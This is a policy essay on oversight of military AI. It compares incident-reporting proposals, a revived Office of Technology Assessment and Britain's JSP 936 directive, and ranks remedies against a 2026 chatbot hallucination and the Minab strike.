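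The United States created its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly because of that crash. Pilots and others can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes names and shares the lessons. NASA runs the system so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator, which can punish them. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. These reports are voluntary, but airlines must report accidents to a separate agency that investigates them.

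People working with military AI have similarly failed to share warnings. FEMA's staff knew that their damage-assessment model confused types of dwelling but did not record the problem. One of CNN's sources said that the intelligence agencies had encountered other chatbot "hallucinations" before the report about the ship. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents.

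A House subcommittee proposed an AI incident-reporting system for the Pentagon in May 2026, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The defence secretary would have to require prompt reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities and choose an official to receive them. The official would sort cases by whether they needed a response locally, from one programme or across the department. In the most serious cases, the official would require a plan for fixing the problem and proof that the fixes were in place before anyone continued using the system.

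With that last power, the proposal would do more than collect reports. It also covers near misses, defined as events in which an AI system's behavior could foreseeably have caused serious harm. The false report about the ship would almost certainly qualify. The strike on the school at Minab might not, because the definition depends on what the AI system did, and Maven may have processed an old record as designed. A better definition would include cases in which people misunderstood what the software checked.

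Wiley Rein objects that the definitions are very broad, that the extra work could slow adoption, and that suppliers might hesitate to share unfinished models if every fault led to a report. The firm also points out that the draft protects people from punishment only "on the basis of that report alone", which leaves a contractor to worry about what else the Pentagon might hold against it.

The breadth could quickly produce too many reports to handle. If one in every 1,000 of GenAI.mil's 2 million weekly users reported a bad answer, the official would receive 2,000 reports a week. Software could group similar reports, but people would still have to investigate the serious ones. The official would also work for the Pentagon rather than an outside body like NASA. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring yearly reports to Congress from 2027 to 2031, with an unclassified version.

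A rival Senate proposal, Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, would create confidential and anonymous channels for reporting safety concerns and misuse of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. It would also require records of how the military selected targets, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision. The two ideas would work well together, because a report of a bad strike is of limited use if nobody kept the evidence.

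### Technical advisers for Congress

A yearly report on AI incidents would go to committees whose members may struggle to interpret it. Congress once had its own experts for this at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to explain technical questions to its committees. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office's work. In its last years the office had about 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of a little over $20 million, roughly double that at today's prices.

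One of its studies dealt with a question much like those military AI raises. In 1988 the office examined President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, whose software nobody could test in a real attack. It judged that the system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in war. The Pentagon had an obvious interest in a more optimistic answer, and few members of Congress could have assessed the risk themselves.

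A new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Critics thought its studies took too long and that other bodies could do the work. GAO has since built up a technology team that does some of it. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again. A smaller version with 20 people who hold security clearances might be enough for military AI.

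These advisers would need access as well as clearances, and access may be harder to get. President Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with it on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. An adviser who asked Palantir how often Maven misidentified vehicles might therefore have to deal with the White House too. Congress can still issue subpoenas, but only if the party that controls a committee wants to.

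That may soon change. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee, wants more public testimony from senior officials and a revived subcommittee on oversight and investigations. This would give Congress more chances to question officials, but it would still need people who know what to ask.

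### What Britain's rules have achieved

Britain assigns responsibility for military AI more formally than the United States does. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), applies to the whole ministry and the armed forces. Each organisation within defence must have a senior officer for responsible AI, who submits a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. The law firm Burges Salmon lists further duties, including continuous monitoring in use, safety assessments that cover risks specific to AI, and checks on suppliers and the origins of their data. Novel, risky or contentious uses may need a minister's approval.

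The ministry's 2025 report has the best public evidence on whether people follow these rules. All 17 organisations it lists, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had named a senior officer, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry says most had a good understanding of where they used AI, though a minority reported not using it yet.

These are signs that organisations have set up the required procedures, but they don't show whether those procedures catch bad systems. The report gives no count of systems assessed, rejected, delayed or withdrawn, and it relies on the organisations' own written accounts. The senior officers are explicitly not testers or certifiers, so an organisation could comply with much of the policy on paper while learning very little about how its software fails.

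The ministry concludes that governance matches the amount of AI in use. Yet every statement behind its report identified a shortage of qualified people, which the ministry calls the most significant challenge. It also describes its own progress as "formative". Governance can match current use despite the shortage if the organisations use little AI for now, but the shortage would matter more as they adopt more.

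There is little evidence from elsewhere. The SSRO, the small body that regulates defence contracts awarded without competition, has published a statement that its staff review all AI outputs for accuracy, so the policy has reached at least one office, though that office does not select targets. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an automated summary of a research paper, reports eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive to real cases, including managing evidence and how people and AI work together. According to the summary, the paper found the directive a sound foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills.

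Britain has been more realistic than the Pentagon about the cost of responsible AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) state that "Responsible AI is not free" and call for budgets to cover training and technical checks. The panel includes outside experts, some of them critics, and had met ten times by October 2025. But it is only advisory, so Britain too lacks an independent body that can stop a project.

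### Guardrails in law or clearer procedures?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* in October 2026. In it, Allison McManus argues that Congress should use the defence law for 2027 to make the Pentagon uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by contrast, argues that the Pentagon must field AI faster, and that uncertainty about testing, buying and other requirements has held it back.

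*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that each project write an assurance plan for showing that its system is trustworthy and for continuing to check it in use. The project would gather the evidence before fielding the system and maintain that evidence afterwards. The paper attributes most of the expected time savings to clear and consistent requirements, because developers would know from the start what they had to prove.

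These positions overlap, since a legal guardrail also has to specify what developers must prove. They differ mainly in who can remove the requirements. The Pentagon can rewrite its own procedures, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive them, but neither can set aside a law. That is a strong argument for writing basic duties into law, such as testing a weapon before use and keeping records. The Senate committee's version of the bill does some of this. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would make the existing review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement, and would require that operators can intervene and that the system records how it selected its targets.

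Laws are a poor place for technical details, though. A threshold that makes sense for this year's models could be useless in two years, and Congress may not update it. The Pentagon should set these details and publish them where it can. The House subcommittee's draft roughly follows this division. It would order the Pentagon to update its policies for autonomous weapons and extend them to software that materially influences decisions to use force, which would probably include Maven. The department would then write the detailed requirements for testing, human involvement and audits.

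Neither approach would help much without enough staff. Clearer requirements will speed up projects if they are slow because nobody knows the requirements, but not if they are slow because three reviewers have 300 systems to look at. Rules on weapons could also miss much of the danger to civilians. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, warn that current efforts in Congress leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

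In mid-November, it was still uncertain whether any of this would become law. Greenberg Traurig reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to start debate on its own bill. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass the compromise before the new members take their seats in January, both bills expire and lawmakers will have to start again.

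### Which remedies should come first?

The two failures of 2026 are a useful test of proposed remedies, because a sensible-sounding one might have prevented neither. A label would probably have exposed the error about the ship earlier. A technical specialist in the command might also have caught it earlier, if the analyst had thought to ask. Shared reports of earlier hallucinations could have made the analyst more careful, but people often ignore general warnings.

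Minab is a harder case. Independent testers might have discovered that Maven did not flag old records, and technical staff could have told Centcom's officers, but that would have helped only if commanders had then made time to check. A label would not have helped, because the mistake came from a human-made database. The surest fixes, an up-to-date record and a civilian-harm review, require no knowledge of AI.

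The ranking below is a judgment based primarily on evidence and ease of adoption, and on the two cases where the call is close.

| Remedy | Evidence that it helps | Ease of adoption | Might it have stopped the ship error? | Might it have stopped the Minab error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent testers | Good for weapons in general, less for AI | Moderate: the posts existed until 2025, but Hegseth cut them | Perhaps | Perhaps |
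| 2. Contract terms | Fairly good, from purchases that lacked them | Easy: the Pentagon can write them itself | No | Unlikely |
| 3. Labels | Little beyond the ship case | Very easy | Probably | No |
| 4. Technical staff | Fairly good, though mostly from successful projects | Hard: few people have the skills | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| 5. Incident reports | Good in aviation, untested for military AI | Moderate: a draft law exists | Perhaps | Unlikely |
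| 6. Advisers for Congress | Some useful past studies | Hard: needs money and access | No | No |

Technical staff rank only fourth because they are hard to hire, but several of the other remedies depend on them. A contract that gives the government access to a model is of little use if nobody can examine the model, and whoever investigates an incident report must be able to tell a bad model from bad data. The Pentagon should therefore start hiring at once, even though hiring will take longer to produce results than a new contract clause.

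Every remedy could also turn into paperwork. A yearly statement that a system is "responsible" adds nothing if nobody tested the system, and a label that appears on every page adds nothing either. The number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon had already risen from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO data cited by Fortune (2026). Emil Michael described using AI to draft such a report in five hours instead of 200.

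If every report took 200 hours, 1,400 of them would occupy about 160 people full-time, more than ten times the number of reviewers in the illustration above. Many reports probably take much less time, and some are valuable. But Congress could drop the ones that nobody reads and ask for a few facts that a chatbot can't supply from old documents, such as how many AI systems failed their last test and what the Pentagon did about the failures.
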